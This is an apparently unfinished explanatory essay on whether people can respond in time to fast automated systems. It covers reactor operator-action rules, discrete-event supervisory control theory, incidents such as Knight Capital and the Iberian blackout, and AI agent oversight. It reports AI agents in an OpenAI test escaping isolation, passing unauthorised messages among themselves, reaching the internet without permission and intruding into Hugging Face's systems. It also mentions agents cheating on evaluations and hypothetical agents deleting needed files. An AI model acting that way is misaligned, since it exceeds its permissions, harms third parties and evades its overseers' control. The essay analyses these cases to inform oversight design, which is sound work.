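After a large pipe break, emergency pumps first take water from a storage tank. Before the tank is empty, somebody has to switch the pumps to the water that has collected at the bottom of the reactor building. In a 1997 notice, the NRC described a plant where the switch took more than ten manual actions after the tank's low-level alarm, besides the valves that moved automatically. The plant had set the alarm level to give the operators a certain amount of time.

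In this made-up example, 300 cubic metres of usable water remain when the alarm sounds, and the pumps draw 15 cubic metres a minute.

| Item | Time |
|---|---|
| **Time available** (300 ÷ 15) | **20 min** |
| Acknowledge the alarm and find the procedure | 2 min |
| Check that enough water has collected in the building | 1 min |
| Operate 11 valves and pumps, at a minute each | 11 min |
| **Time required** | **14 min** |
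| Margin: notice and reverse a wrong valve movement | 4 min |
| **Time required plus margin** | **18 min** |

On paper, the action passes by two minutes. The time available exceeds the time required by only six minutes, so the NRC's staff would examine it closely.

Suppose the plant then tests its six crews in the simulator and they take 12, 13, 13, 14, 15 and 17 minutes. The average is 14 minutes, as estimated. But the slowest crew needs 21 minutes with the margin added, and the tank lasts 20. The engineers can't credit the action as it stands, even though every crew finished before the water ran out.

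The engineers could automate four of the valves. If that saved four minutes, the slowest crew would need 17 minutes including the margin. They could also raise the alarm level so that another 30 cubic metres remained when it sounded, which would add two minutes to the time available, just enough for that crew. The pumps would then switch over sooner, when less water had collected in the building, so the engineers would have to check that the pumps could still draw from it. Retraining only the slowest crew would be cheaper, but the margin would then depend on who is on shift.

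### Thirty minutes in other countries

The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) requires that existing reactors not need an operator to start a safety system in the first 30 minutes of an accident. A company has to justify any exception and back it with clear procedures that its crews regularly practise in a simulator. Germany applied a 30-minute rule to its reactors until it closed the last of them in April 2023. The IAEA's guidance on safety analysis gives 30 minutes as an example of the minimum time before relying on an operator's action in the control room, and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.

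The British rule is similar, but its clock starts when the plant signals to the operators that it needs a safety system, whereas WENRA's starts with the event. If a fault takes five minutes to set off an alarm, the plant must stay safe without operator action for 35 minutes after the fault under the British rule and 30 under WENRA's.

ONR uses a timeline to decide whether designers may rely on a crew's action. The designers estimate when the crew will have noticed the problem, diagnosed it and planned a response. They then assume the crew starts to act at that moment or at the 30th minute, whichever is later. The action must be complete before the last moment at which the safety system can start and still bring the plant to a safe state.

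The British and American methods can give different answers for the same plant. Suppose a crew needs 12 minutes to understand an accident and 6 minutes to start a pump, and the pump must be running within 34 minutes of the alarm. Under the American method, the crew needs 18 minutes, or 26 with an 8-minute margin, so the NRC could accept the action after a close review. Under the British rule, the analysis assumes the crew starts at minute 30 and finishes at minute 36, two minutes too late. The designers would have to automate the pump, give the plant more time or argue for an exception. If the plant could wait 40 minutes, both regulators could accept the action.

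The British 30-minute period doesn't restart with each new development in an accident. If a tank runs low two hours in, the rules don't require another 30 minutes before the company can rely on the crew, who have had time to understand what is happening. The company still has to show that the crew can switch the pumps over in time.

### Three days without an operator

Some newer reactors have much longer grace periods. Westinghouse claims its AP1000 can keep its fuel cool for 72 hours after an accident without operator action or outside electricity. Water held above the reactor flows into it by gravity. Heat passes through the wall of the steel containment that encloses the reactor, while water from a tank on the roof runs down the outside and evaporates.

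The amount of water limits how long this cooling lasts. An AP1000 produces about 3,400 megawatts of heat at full power, and in the three days after a shutdown the fuel still gives off roughly 0.5% of that on average, or 17 megawatts. Removing this heat by evaporation takes about 2,000 tonnes of water. Somebody has to refill the tank after three days, which gives people 72 hours to find a pump.

This is six times the upper end of the IAEA's typical range, and it removes most of the need to calculate whether somebody can act within ten or twenty minutes. But the grace period depends on the automatic valves opening. It also depends on operators leaving a working system alone, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island interfered after four and a half minutes.

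### Are the rules too crude?

ONR says openly that it did not derive the 30 minutes from a study of how long operators need, which would differ for every accident and plant. The rule is meant to make designers install automatic systems large enough to cope alone. The 30 minutes are also only a minimum, so a crew that needs 40 minutes to diagnose an accident counts as ready only after 40.

Korean licensing analyses of accidents other than loss of coolant assume that operators do nothing for 30 minutes, whether the accident is fairly common or extremely rare. For the more common accidents, this assumption may be too pessimistic, making the calculated result worse than what would really happen. The ANS standard instead varies this delay with the type of event.

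ONR allows exceptions where the task is simple. For example, a crane driver who hears an alarm is already at the controls, and the right response is always to stop the crane, so the driver doesn't need half an hour to decide what to do. For estimates of overall risk, as opposed to the design of safety systems, ONR wants realistic response times.

The American method avoids the fixed number but relies on simulator tests, in which the crew knows that something is about to fail. Drivers in take-over experiments were about a second faster the second time, and a control-room crew that trains regularly has responded to simulated failures many times. The same crew would probably be slower on a quiet night after years without an accident.

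The NRC deals with part of this. Companies must include display and control failures in the tests, and they must try actions outside the control room on the real equipment or an accurate copy, allowing for walking time, poor lighting and harsh conditions. When the NRC published a draft of the method in 2009, commenters asked for more guidance on uncertainty, and the margin is its main answer. But a margin based on the time to recover from a mistake may not allow for surprise. The European half hour protects better against this, because a fast result in the simulator can't shorten it.

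The rule limits what designers may count on, but it leaves operators free to act sooner if they can help, so it does not take away a chance to stop the accident early, as critics also worry. According to ONR, operators should be able to start a safety system before the automatic signal does and to repair one that has failed, but not to switch off a working system while the protection signal still calls for it. By this standard, the operators at Three Mile Island would have been allowed to close the leaking valve in the first minute but not to stop the injection pumps.

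The restriction is safe only if the signal is correct. Boeing's MCAS relied on a single sensor, and pilots unable to override it would have had no way to recover when that sensor failed. Reactor protection systems compare several independent sensors and typically act only when at least two agree. This makes a false signal much less likely, though a shared software error could still produce one.

### Accidents that somebody has calculated

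Both methods depend on how long the plant can go without operator action, which engineers calculate for a particular accident. They choose the break, the failed equipment and the starting conditions, then work out when the fuel would overheat. If nobody has thought of an accident, engineers have not calculated this time and cannot compare it with the time the crew needs to respond.

Nuclear engineers know their accidents unusually well, but they missed the combination that occurred at Three Mile Island, where a relief valve stuck open and operators cut back the emergency injection. The same combination had occurred in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The fuel there was unharmed because the reactor was running at low power and the operators found the open valve after about 20 minutes. After Three Mile Island, the NRC issued a bulletin telling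 power companies to look for similar events in their own records.

Regulators relax the fixed times for accidents worse than those the plant's design covers. ONR doesn't apply the 30-minute rule to such severe accidents and accepts realistic estimates. It tells inspectors to treat claims about early operator action with considerable caution, because the operators will have experienced these accidents only in exercises and in simulators whose models are limited.

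Since Three Mile Island, emergency procedures have relied less on operators recognising the accident. Operators respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure or coolant close to boiling, and the procedure gives the response whatever the cause, so a crew can protect the fuel before diagnosing the accident. But a designer can't tell from symptoms how much time operators would have in an accident whose course nobody has calculated.

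## When does harm leave time for a human response?

For a reactor, engineers can calculate how long the plant will last and how long the crew will take. Anyone supervising a fast machine faces the same comparison, which is the fourth condition for supervisory control:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

The time it takes to notice a fault also reduces the time left to respond. In the tank heater with its set point mistyped as 170 °C, the liquid reaches 100 °C after about four and a half minutes. If an alarm sounds at 90 °C, only 80 seconds remain. An operator who needs two minutes to reach the panel will be too late, even though two minutes is less than half the total time to harm.

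Engineers in chemical plants call the right-hand side the process safety time, which is the time from a failure to the dangerous event that follows if no protection acts. A common rule of thumb gives the protection half of this time to act, including the sensor delay and the time any valves take to close. An automatic cut-off on the heater would then have to finish acting within two and a quarter minutes, before the tank passes about 82 °C.

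Carmakers use a similar quantity, the fault-tolerant time interval, from ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. It is the shortest time from a fault to a possible dangerous event if the car's safety mechanisms do nothing. Suppose a steering fault accelerates a car sideways at 3 metres per second squared, and the car is 90 centimetres from the edge of its lane. The car leaves the lane in less than 0.8 seconds. In the take-over studies, drivers who were reading when a warning sounded took about 2.15 seconds to respond, so the electronics have to detect the fault and switch off the steering motor themselves.

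### Undoing an action and undoing its consequences

If someone can undo an action without too much effort or expense, the deadline for a human response moves from the moment of harm to the last moment when the action can be undone. The supervisor has to detect the mistake, decide what to do and reverse the action before then. A person who deletes the wrong e-mail loses it at once, but if the e-mail stays in a bin for 30 days, the person has 30 days to notice and restore it.

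Undoing an action usually takes more work the longer people wait. Suppose a shop installs a faulty update to its database. It can restore a copy made just before the update, but staff then have to re-enter every order placed since. At 200 orders an hour, that means 20 orders after six minutes and 2,000 after ten hours. If the staff can re-enter at most 400, they have two hours to restore the copy, even if the shop keeps it for a year.

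Undoing an action doesn't always undo its consequences. Some office software can recall an e-mail by removing it from the recipient's inbox, but a competitor who has already read a price list sent by mistake still knows the prices. Recall prevents this only until somebody opens the message, which may be after 30 seconds or the next morning, and the sender usually can't tell which. Sometimes people can deal with a consequence without undoing the action. For example, they can't make a leaked password secret again, but they can change it so that the leaked one no longer works.

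### Which events can a supervisor prevent?

Ramadge and Wonham's theory, which uses the term "supervisory control" in a separate, mathematical sense, gives an exact version of this. Their survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), describes a system by the order of the events it produces. One of its examples is a machine that is idle, working or down. The machine can start, finish, break down and be repaired. "Start, break down, repair" is a possible sequence, while "start, repair" isn't. The set of all possible sequences is called L.

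The designer then writes a specification K, the set of acceptable sequences. K̄ ("K-bar") contains these sequences and all their beginnings, because a system has to pass through the beginnings to complete an acceptable sequence. A supervisor watches the events and can disable some of them, called controllable events, such as starting the machine. It can't disable the uncontrollable events, such as a breakdown, which make up the set Σu.

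A supervisor can enforce K only if

K̄Σu ∩ L ⊆ K̄

which is the form that *Coordination Control of Discrete-Event Systems Revisited* (2013) gives. To check it, take any acceptable history and add one uncontrollable event. If the result can really happen, it must still be acceptable. *Supervisory Control for Behavior Composition* (2016) puts it as a system that uncontrollable events can't "push" outside the specification. A rule that the machine must never break down fails this test as soon as the machine is working, so the only way to enforce the rule is never to start it.

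The supervisor generally has to step in before the system reaches a state from which an uncontrollable event could cause harm. In an example from *Marking Data-Informativity and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2026), a robot must stay out of a danger state. An uncontrollable move leads there from one neighbouring state, so the supervisor has to keep the robot out of that neighbouring state too. Every specification has a largest part that uncontrollable events cannot lead out of, and a designer who computes it restricts the system no more than necessary.

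This assumes that the supervisor sees every event. If some are hidden, K must also be "observable", according to *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026). Roughly, when two histories look the same to the supervisor, the same decision has to be right for both.

The basic theory doesn't model time, so differences in speed matter only when the designer classifies events as controllable or uncontrollable. If an event happens before the supervisor's command can arrive, the designer should count it as uncontrollable, even if there is a switch for it. *Overview of Networked Control with Imperfect Communication Channels* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reviews attempts to include such delays, which standard theory ignores. One of the models it covers allows several uncontrollable events to occur between one command and the next. Most of this work assumes a known maximum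 delay.

Another approach treats the passing of time as an event. In *Supervision Localization of Timed Discrete-Event Systems* (2013), an event called "tick" marks each unit of time, and the supervisor can make certain "forcible" events happen before the next tick. An emergency stop that always works within one tick would be forcible. In the original theory, the supervisor can only forbid events.

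### A deletion with and without a holding period

Suppose an AI agent is tidying a company's shared drive, and the files it selects for deletion include a contract the company still needs. Let d be the event that the agent orders the contract's deletion, and e the event that the storage system permanently erases it. The possible histories are ε (nothing has happened), d, and d followed by e. The company can accept ε and d, so K̄ = {ε, d}.

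| Arrangement | Uncontrollable events | K̄Σu ∩ L | Can a supervisor enforce K? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes files and the system erases them at once | d, e | {d, de} | No, because de is outside K̄ |
| The agent asks before each deletion | e | {de} | No, so the supervisor has to refuse d |
| Deleted files wait 30 days before the system erases them | d | {d} | Yes |

In the first arrangement, the erasure follows the order within milliseconds and nobody can stop it. In the second, a person has to recognise the contract before approving the deletion, because the approval is final. In the third, with the holding period, the agent can work at full speed and the person can cancel the erasure at any time in the next 30 days. K and L are the same in all three rows, so the holding period helps only because it makes e controllable.

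Like a veto window, the holding period must be at least as long as the time between reviews plus the time needed to decide. If reviews are weekly and asking a file's owner takes a day, the period must be at least eight days. A two-day period would save only about one file in seven. In the theory, every event is either controllable or uncontrollable, so a careful designer would count e as uncontrollable if the period were two days.

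The agent must also have no permission to empty the holding area, or e becomes uncontrollable again. If a payment program reads the contract every morning, it fails on the first morning the file is missing, and restoring the file a week later doesn't pay that week's suppliers on time.

### Three failures by the clock

Official investigations and company reports give fairly exact times for three failures that unfolded at very different speeds. All three led to reports because they went badly, so they can't show how often people step in soon enough.

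| | Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | Iberian blackout, 28 April 2025 | Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early sign | 8:01 | 10:30 | Late May |
| Damage begins | 9:30 | 12:32:57 | 11 July |
| Damage complete or stopped | About 10:15 | 12:33:21 | 13 July |
| Time from early sign to damage | 89 minutes | About 2 hours | About 6 weeks |
| Time from start to end of damage | 45 minutes | 24 seconds | 2 days |

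**Knight Capital** was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US stock market regulator. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. A technician failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. When the market opened, old code on that server kept sending orders for customers who already had their shares. It turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million.

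Knight's senior staff quickly noticed positions piling up in one account at the opening. If the positions grew evenly, they passed the account's $2 million limit in less than a second, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. One of its trading groups did have an automatic shutdown for some strategies. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly see where the new ones came from.

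The staff then looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began sending wrong orders too. The SEC found that Knight had given its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. They could have disconnected it without first finding the cause. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so at that rate a rule to disconnect after five minutes might have limited it to around $50 million.

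Knight also had an earlier chance to respond. Starting at 8:01, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 e-mails that named the order router and an error in it. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The messages are probably easier to interpret now than they were that morning. But searching for the cause at 8:01 would have cost nothing, and after 9:30 it cost millions a minute. Afterward, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, and Knight had to get rid of the rest at a loss.

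**The Iberian blackout** left no time for a human response once the damage had begun. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by an expert panel of European grid operators and regulators, gives the timeline. The voltage in Spain had been varying noticeably since 10:30. At 12:32:57, 355 megawatts of generation disconnected in Granada because the voltage was too high. Another 727 megawatts disconnected 19 seconds later, and 928 megawatts a second after that. Many of these generators had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each loss pushed it up further. At 12:33:21 the last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected, and mainland Spain and Portugal lost power.

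Shunt reactors, which lower voltage, helped Spanish operators keep the voltage stable until 12:32. About 58% of the reactor capacity was connected at that point, and operators had disconnected some reactors earlier, when the voltage was too low. Reactors have to be switched by hand, and there was no time to connect the rest.

In Ramadge and Wonham's terms, the generators' disconnections were uncontrollable events. The operators could prevent the blackout only by keeping the voltage well below the level that triggered the disconnections, just as the supervisor has to keep the robot out of the state next to the dangerous one. The panel found that Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, which left only a small margin below the disconnection level.

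Automatic equipment disconnected customers, which is the right response when generation is short and the frequency falls, but this couldn't stop a collapse caused by excessive voltage. A designer who replaces a slow person with a fast machine therefore still has to build it for the right fault. The panel named a combination of causes, and recommended better voltage control by generators and defence plans that cover fast voltage changes. Engineers restored power in 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade publication Digital Substation, but they couldn't recover the day's lost work.

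**The Hugging Face intrusion** developed over weeks. OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could find and exploit security flaws. The agents got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. All but two of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The date of the 27 June alert comes from OpenAI's technical report, as cited in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The date the intrusion ended comes from Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, as cited in Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*.

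| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a message for other agents, which were supposed to be separate |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices such messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert goes off, and on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident, and tests later resume |
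| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | The intrusion ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces it, without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI starts a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion |

Hugging Face took about two days, over a weekend, to detect and end the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that serious alerts now reach a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

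OpenAI had far more time. Its employees had seen the unauthorised messages more than six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face, but the people who handled the July outage didn't know about them or understand what they meant. Knight's staff saw the problem but couldn't find its cause, whereas OpenAI's staff traced the June alert to the agents' unauthorised messages and still let the test continue. Some of the signs must have looked minor at the time, but the company concludes that they should have led to an earlier response.

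OpenAI has since set a 30-minute limit on its response to the most severe alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within that time that the alert is false. An unresolved alert therefore leads to a stop, whereas Knight's system kept trading while people looked for the cause. A company can pause a test with little disruption and restart it later, which isn't true of a power grid.

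Whether 30 minutes is short enough depends on the time to harm, which OpenAI's post does not estimate. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 actions by the agents. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a summary of its reconstruction, dates the first to 9 July, which implies an average of one action every 20 to 25 seconds. At that rate, agents could take about 80 more actions in half an hour. An early enough alert would make up for this delay. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, in which software checks the reasoning that models write down as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. However, OpenAI was assessing its own system and already knew what to look for. It also intends to make shutdown fully automatic for severe cases.

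Hugging Face could reverse part of the damage by replacing stolen credentials and rebuilding the affected machines. Axios reported that the agents had also downloaded four private code repositories. Deleting those copies doesn't prove that nobody else has seen them, particularly since some private test data ended up in a public dataset.

In the deletion example, a supervisor could rely on the holding period because L included every sequence of events that could happen. OpenAI had tested the isolation of its agents and believed it worked, so its safeguards didn't account for the agents reaching another company's servers. Ramadge and Wonham's condition covers only the sequences in L, and an agent that searches for new ways to reach its goal may find a sequence that its designers left out of L.

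## What changes when the machine also plans?

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that people could lose control of a machine simply by being slower than it. He accepted that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but they may do so long after it has finished its task, when criticism no longer helps. He compared this to a driver who reacts to a wall after the car has hit it.

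### Wiener's argument and Samuel's reply

Wiener's main example was an IBM program that played checkers. Such programs scored each possible move by weighting features of the position, such as pieces gained and mobility. The learning version also reviewed past games and adjusted the weights to fit those that ended in a win. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, it could beat its programmer with tactics he might not have foreseen.

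Wiener also pointed out that an off switch is no use to someone who doesn't know when to press it. A patient with locomotor ataxia has working muscles but can't stand up, because he can't sense where his limbs are. Similarly, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may go bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. If people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, Wiener concluded, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

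Arthur Samuel, who had written the draughts program, replied in Science four months later. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he denied that a machine has a will. He argued that its apparent intentions are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel (1981) held much the same view two decades later. In comments he drafted for P. R. Masani, the editor of Wiener's collected works, he called Wiener's fears largely unjustified and objected to blaming the computer for human failings.

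Samuel could be right about where a machine's goals come from without answering Wiener's worry about speed, which was mostly about whether people find out in time what the machine is doing. The owner of the bottle factory goes bankrupt even though the factory has no will and the only intention in it is his own.

Samuel's reply also assumes that a programmer specified the rules. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes software that executes a policy from software that generates one. An autonomous spacecraft, for example, follows a mission plan with branches that engineers wrote beforehand. An AI agent devises a plan after someone gives it a goal in ordinary language. Its tools, permissions and computing power still limit what it can do, but in the shared drive example, no programmer wrote a rule that led the agent to select the contract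 for deletion.

### Which of the supervisor's functions can agents perform?

Sheridan and Hennessy gave the human supervisor five functions in 1984, and AI agents now perform at least part of each.

Agents break a goal into steps and revise them as they go, but they are weaker at deciding what is worth doing. When METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review.

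**Instructing.** One agent can divide a job among others and exchange messages with them for hours or days. This adds a step at which the person's meaning can get lost, even if each agent interprets its instructions reasonably. For example, a manager might ask for a lower computing bill, the first agent might tell a second to cut storage costs, and the second might delete the backups.

METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag test runs in which an agent may have cheated to get a high score. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide the scores.

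**Intervening.** An agent can drop an approach that isn't working and try another. Deciding when it should give up altogether is harder. Foster points out that operating systems can't represent what a program's goal is worth, so they can cut off a program at a fixed limit but can't determine whether it should continue. For now, somebody outside the agent has to set the limit.

Agents can learn by keeping a memory of earlier work that changes how they behave later. On a larger scale, AI models now help to build their successors. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week METR investigation at the AI company Anthropic. Benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI. People were still in control and used the models largely as research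 assistants, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Outsiders can't check much of this because, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

An agent that performs all five functions is itself a supervisor, at least for a while. The person above it supervises a supervisor and may never deal directly with the underlying process.

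### How long are the tasks?

METR has a widely used measure of how much work people can hand to an agent in one go. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. METR has skilled professionals do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve for the probability of success p against the human time t:

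ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b ln t

The horizon is the task length t at which the agent's probability of success p is 50%. For example, an agent that succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks has a horizon of two hours, which is four times the shorter length and a quarter of the longer one.

In 2025 the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model was about 110 minutes, and the frontier horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of tasks, reports faster growth since 2023, with a doubling time of about 131 days.

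By May 2026 METR's tasks were too easy for the best models. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, it warned that values above 16 hours, or two working days, were unreliable. The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), includes much longer and more open-ended tasks and reports that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America, but models do worse at judgement than at coding.

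METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 16-hour horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent works alone, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At five times human speed, an agent takes three hours and 12 minutes to do a task that takes a person 16 hours. A contractor who needed two days would probably show somebody the work after the first. The agent finishes in a morning, so the supervisor may not see the work until it is finished and contains two days' worth of decisions.

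The horizon also overstates agents' abilities in some ways. METR compares them with people who are new to the project, on self-contained tasks that a computer can score. The odds of success vary between tasks of similar length. On tasks about as long as GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again helps only with the last group.

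In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the earlier growth less impressive, but the correction matters less for models whose horizons are already far above 30 minutes. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tasks agents complete inside OpenAI and Google are much shorter than would be expected from METR's figures.

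### Do the four conditions still hold?

**The fast layer settles between interventions.** As with the tank heater, speed alone does not break this condition. Nested control loops work well precisely when their speeds differ, so Wiener was too general in thinking that trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster. The bottle factory's owner is in trouble because he gets the sales figures six months late.

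Longer tasks are more of a problem for this condition than faster machines are. If delegated tasks doubled in length three times, from 16 human hours to 128, the agent in the example would run for almost 26 hours. Someone who reviewed it once a day would see unfinished work, like the impatient operator of the tank heater.

**Only the slow layer changes the target.** Machines have always set some of their own targets. An autopilot's outer loop, for example, changes the pitch target every few seconds. This is harmless because the pitch target also settles once the aircraft reaches the altitude the crew has selected. Tikhonov's theorem requires this settling.

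An agent told to reduce the computing bill may never stop, since it can always look for another saving. It might shut down idle servers, then delete backups, and then delete customer records. The bottle factory had the same fault, because "maximum productivity" sets no stock level at which to stop. An order to keep 10,000 bottles in the warehouse would have stopped production in time.

A goal with a fixed end point solves only part of the problem. An agent that has to bring the bill down to a set amount might move the customer records and then stop. The supervisor can see a stable result, but the agent has already changed who holds the company's data, a decision the company would normally take weeks to make. The separation of time scales breaks down when an agent adopts new subgoals at its own speed on matters that people meant to decide.

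Another difficulty arises when several levels run at similar speeds. In an office, a manager might revise the plan weekly while the staff act on it hourly. If agents do both the planning and the work, each may take minutes. If the working agents have a time constant of ten minutes and the planning agent checks them every two, only 18% of the effect of its last instruction has appeared by the next check. A planning agent that doesn't allow for this lag will keep correcting work that was going well.

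The human supervisor may still see an orderly result if the planner and workers settle into a stable state together, but the plan is no longer useful to monitor. Somebody who read a manager's weekly plan on Monday could still rely on it on Thursday. If an agent's plan can swing back and forth once every ten minutes, the sampling theorem implies that the supervisor would have to check it at least every five minutes to follow it. A designer could restore the gap between human and machine time scales by letting the planning agent change its plan only once a day, but this would slow the work.

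Occasional checks are enough only when trouble develops slowly. An airline crew can check fuel this way because the engines limit how fast the aircraft uses it. No such physical limit applies to an agent that can sign a contract or write to every customer within a second. Designers can set limits for some kinds of trouble. With a spending limit of €500 a day, an agent needs at least 20 days to use up €10,000, so a weekly look at the account is enough. It's much harder to put a daily limit on damage to a company's reputation.

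**The time to harm exceeds the response time, or someone can undo the harm.** Planning makes this condition harder to meet because blocking a harmful step may not end the danger. Unlike a thermostat, an agent that loses access to one tool may find another way to reach its goal. The supervisor then has to detect and understand the new attempt from the beginning.

### Two drives on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove along the rim of Jezero Crater on Mars, on routes planned by Anthropic's Claude models. NASA describes these as the first AI-planned drives on another world. Engineers at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave Claude the same images and data that human planners use. Claude proposed a chain of waypoints, which are fixed locations where the rover takes up a new set of instructions (JPL, *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on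 Mars*).

The drives covered 210 and 246 metres, according to Particle.news' *NASA Confirms Perseverance's First AI-Planned Drives on Mars*. Before sending the plan, the engineers made minor edits and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables in a "digital twin", a detailed simulation of the rover.

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives the signal's travel time as about 20 minutes, so a round trip took about 40. By Ferrell and Sheridan's formula, steering the longer drive from Earth one metre at a time would have required 246 waits of 40 minutes, or almost seven days, while the complete plan required one wait.

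The four conditions held, though the fourth held only because of the review. The rover stopped at the end of its route and waited, so it had settled before anyone planned the next drive. Claude could not revise the route while the rover was moving. The rocks would be in the same places when the commands arrived, so a route that was safe in the simulation was very likely still safe.

Nobody on Earth could have stepped in during the drive. At its top speed of about 150 metres an hour, Perseverance covers 100 metres in 40 minutes. The damage could also have been permanent, as it was for NASA's rover Spirit, which got stuck in soft soil in 2009 and never got out. The engineers therefore looked for mistakes in the plan before sending it to the rover, when a mistake did no harm and they could take as long as they needed to find it.

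Because of the light delay, rover teams have always had to send their instructions in batches, so this review added little delay. An online shop, by contrast, would lose sales if it held back its agent's decisions for a day. The rover's route also had a known start and end, and the engineers could examine the few hundred metres of ground between them in images.

Much of the work people give to agents has neither advantage. METR's typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals new problems. Nobody can review the whole plan beforehand, because most of it doesn't exist until the work is under way. A finished change to a program is more like the rover's route, since a colleague can read and test it before it goes into use.

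The drives are also limited evidence because there were only two, and most of what is known about them comes from NASA and the company that makes the model. The reviewers also belonged to a team that had planned routes by hand for years. Bainbridge's argument about operators losing their skills would apply to the reviewers' successors if AI models planned every drive.

### Can the division of labour survive?

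One view is that people can keep directing the machine from a higher level. Samuel supports this in his reply to Wiener by tracing every subsidiary intention back to a person. Foster expects oversight to consist less of giving commands and more of deciding where to direct limited human attention, but he thinks computer scientists still have to develop tools to make this work, such as resource budgets for agents and contracts that fix what agents may do. Anthropic's researchers still controlled their work after delegating much of it. The weakness of this view is that a supervisor who states only the top-level purpose leaves the trade-offs to the machine, as in the seawater example.

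Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues argued in 2011 for replacing the division with joint work, and their argument fits the METR results well. If models are good at carrying out a task and poor at judging what is useful, they need a person's judgement during the work as well as at the start. But agents can work too fast for this, and nobody could have kept up a discussion with the ones that broke into Hugging Face. Pace was not a problem on Mars, because the rover had to wait for its instructions anyway, and the engineers who edited Claude's route were arguably doing joint work already.

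Wiener comes closest to saying that the division fails once machines set goals. He compared the machine to a slave whose owner wants him to be both intelligent and obedient, and wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". A machine clever enough to be worth having will choose its own means, and through them it may end up directing its owner. Wiener did not conclude that all control was lost, but he thought that when people can't intervene, everything depends on having chosen the right purpose. A similar limit follows from Sheridan and Hennessy's requirement that the supervisor be able to set subgoals, because an agent whose subgoals no person can set is no longer under supervisory control in their sense.

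The rover example is evidence against the strongest form of this view, since Claude chose all the intermediate targets and the engineers still had full control of the result. They kept that control because the plan was fixed before the rover carried it out. When an agent keeps planning while it acts, the supervisor's control depends on how much the agent's subgoals change between reviews.

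## How do people supervise AI agents in practice?

Engineers checking the Mars rover's route could read all of it before the rover moved. Most people who work with AI agents instead give an instruction, follow some of the work and step in when something looks wrong. The most detailed data on this is about programming, where software records every command, and much of it comes from a company that sells the agents.

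### How long do agents run alone?

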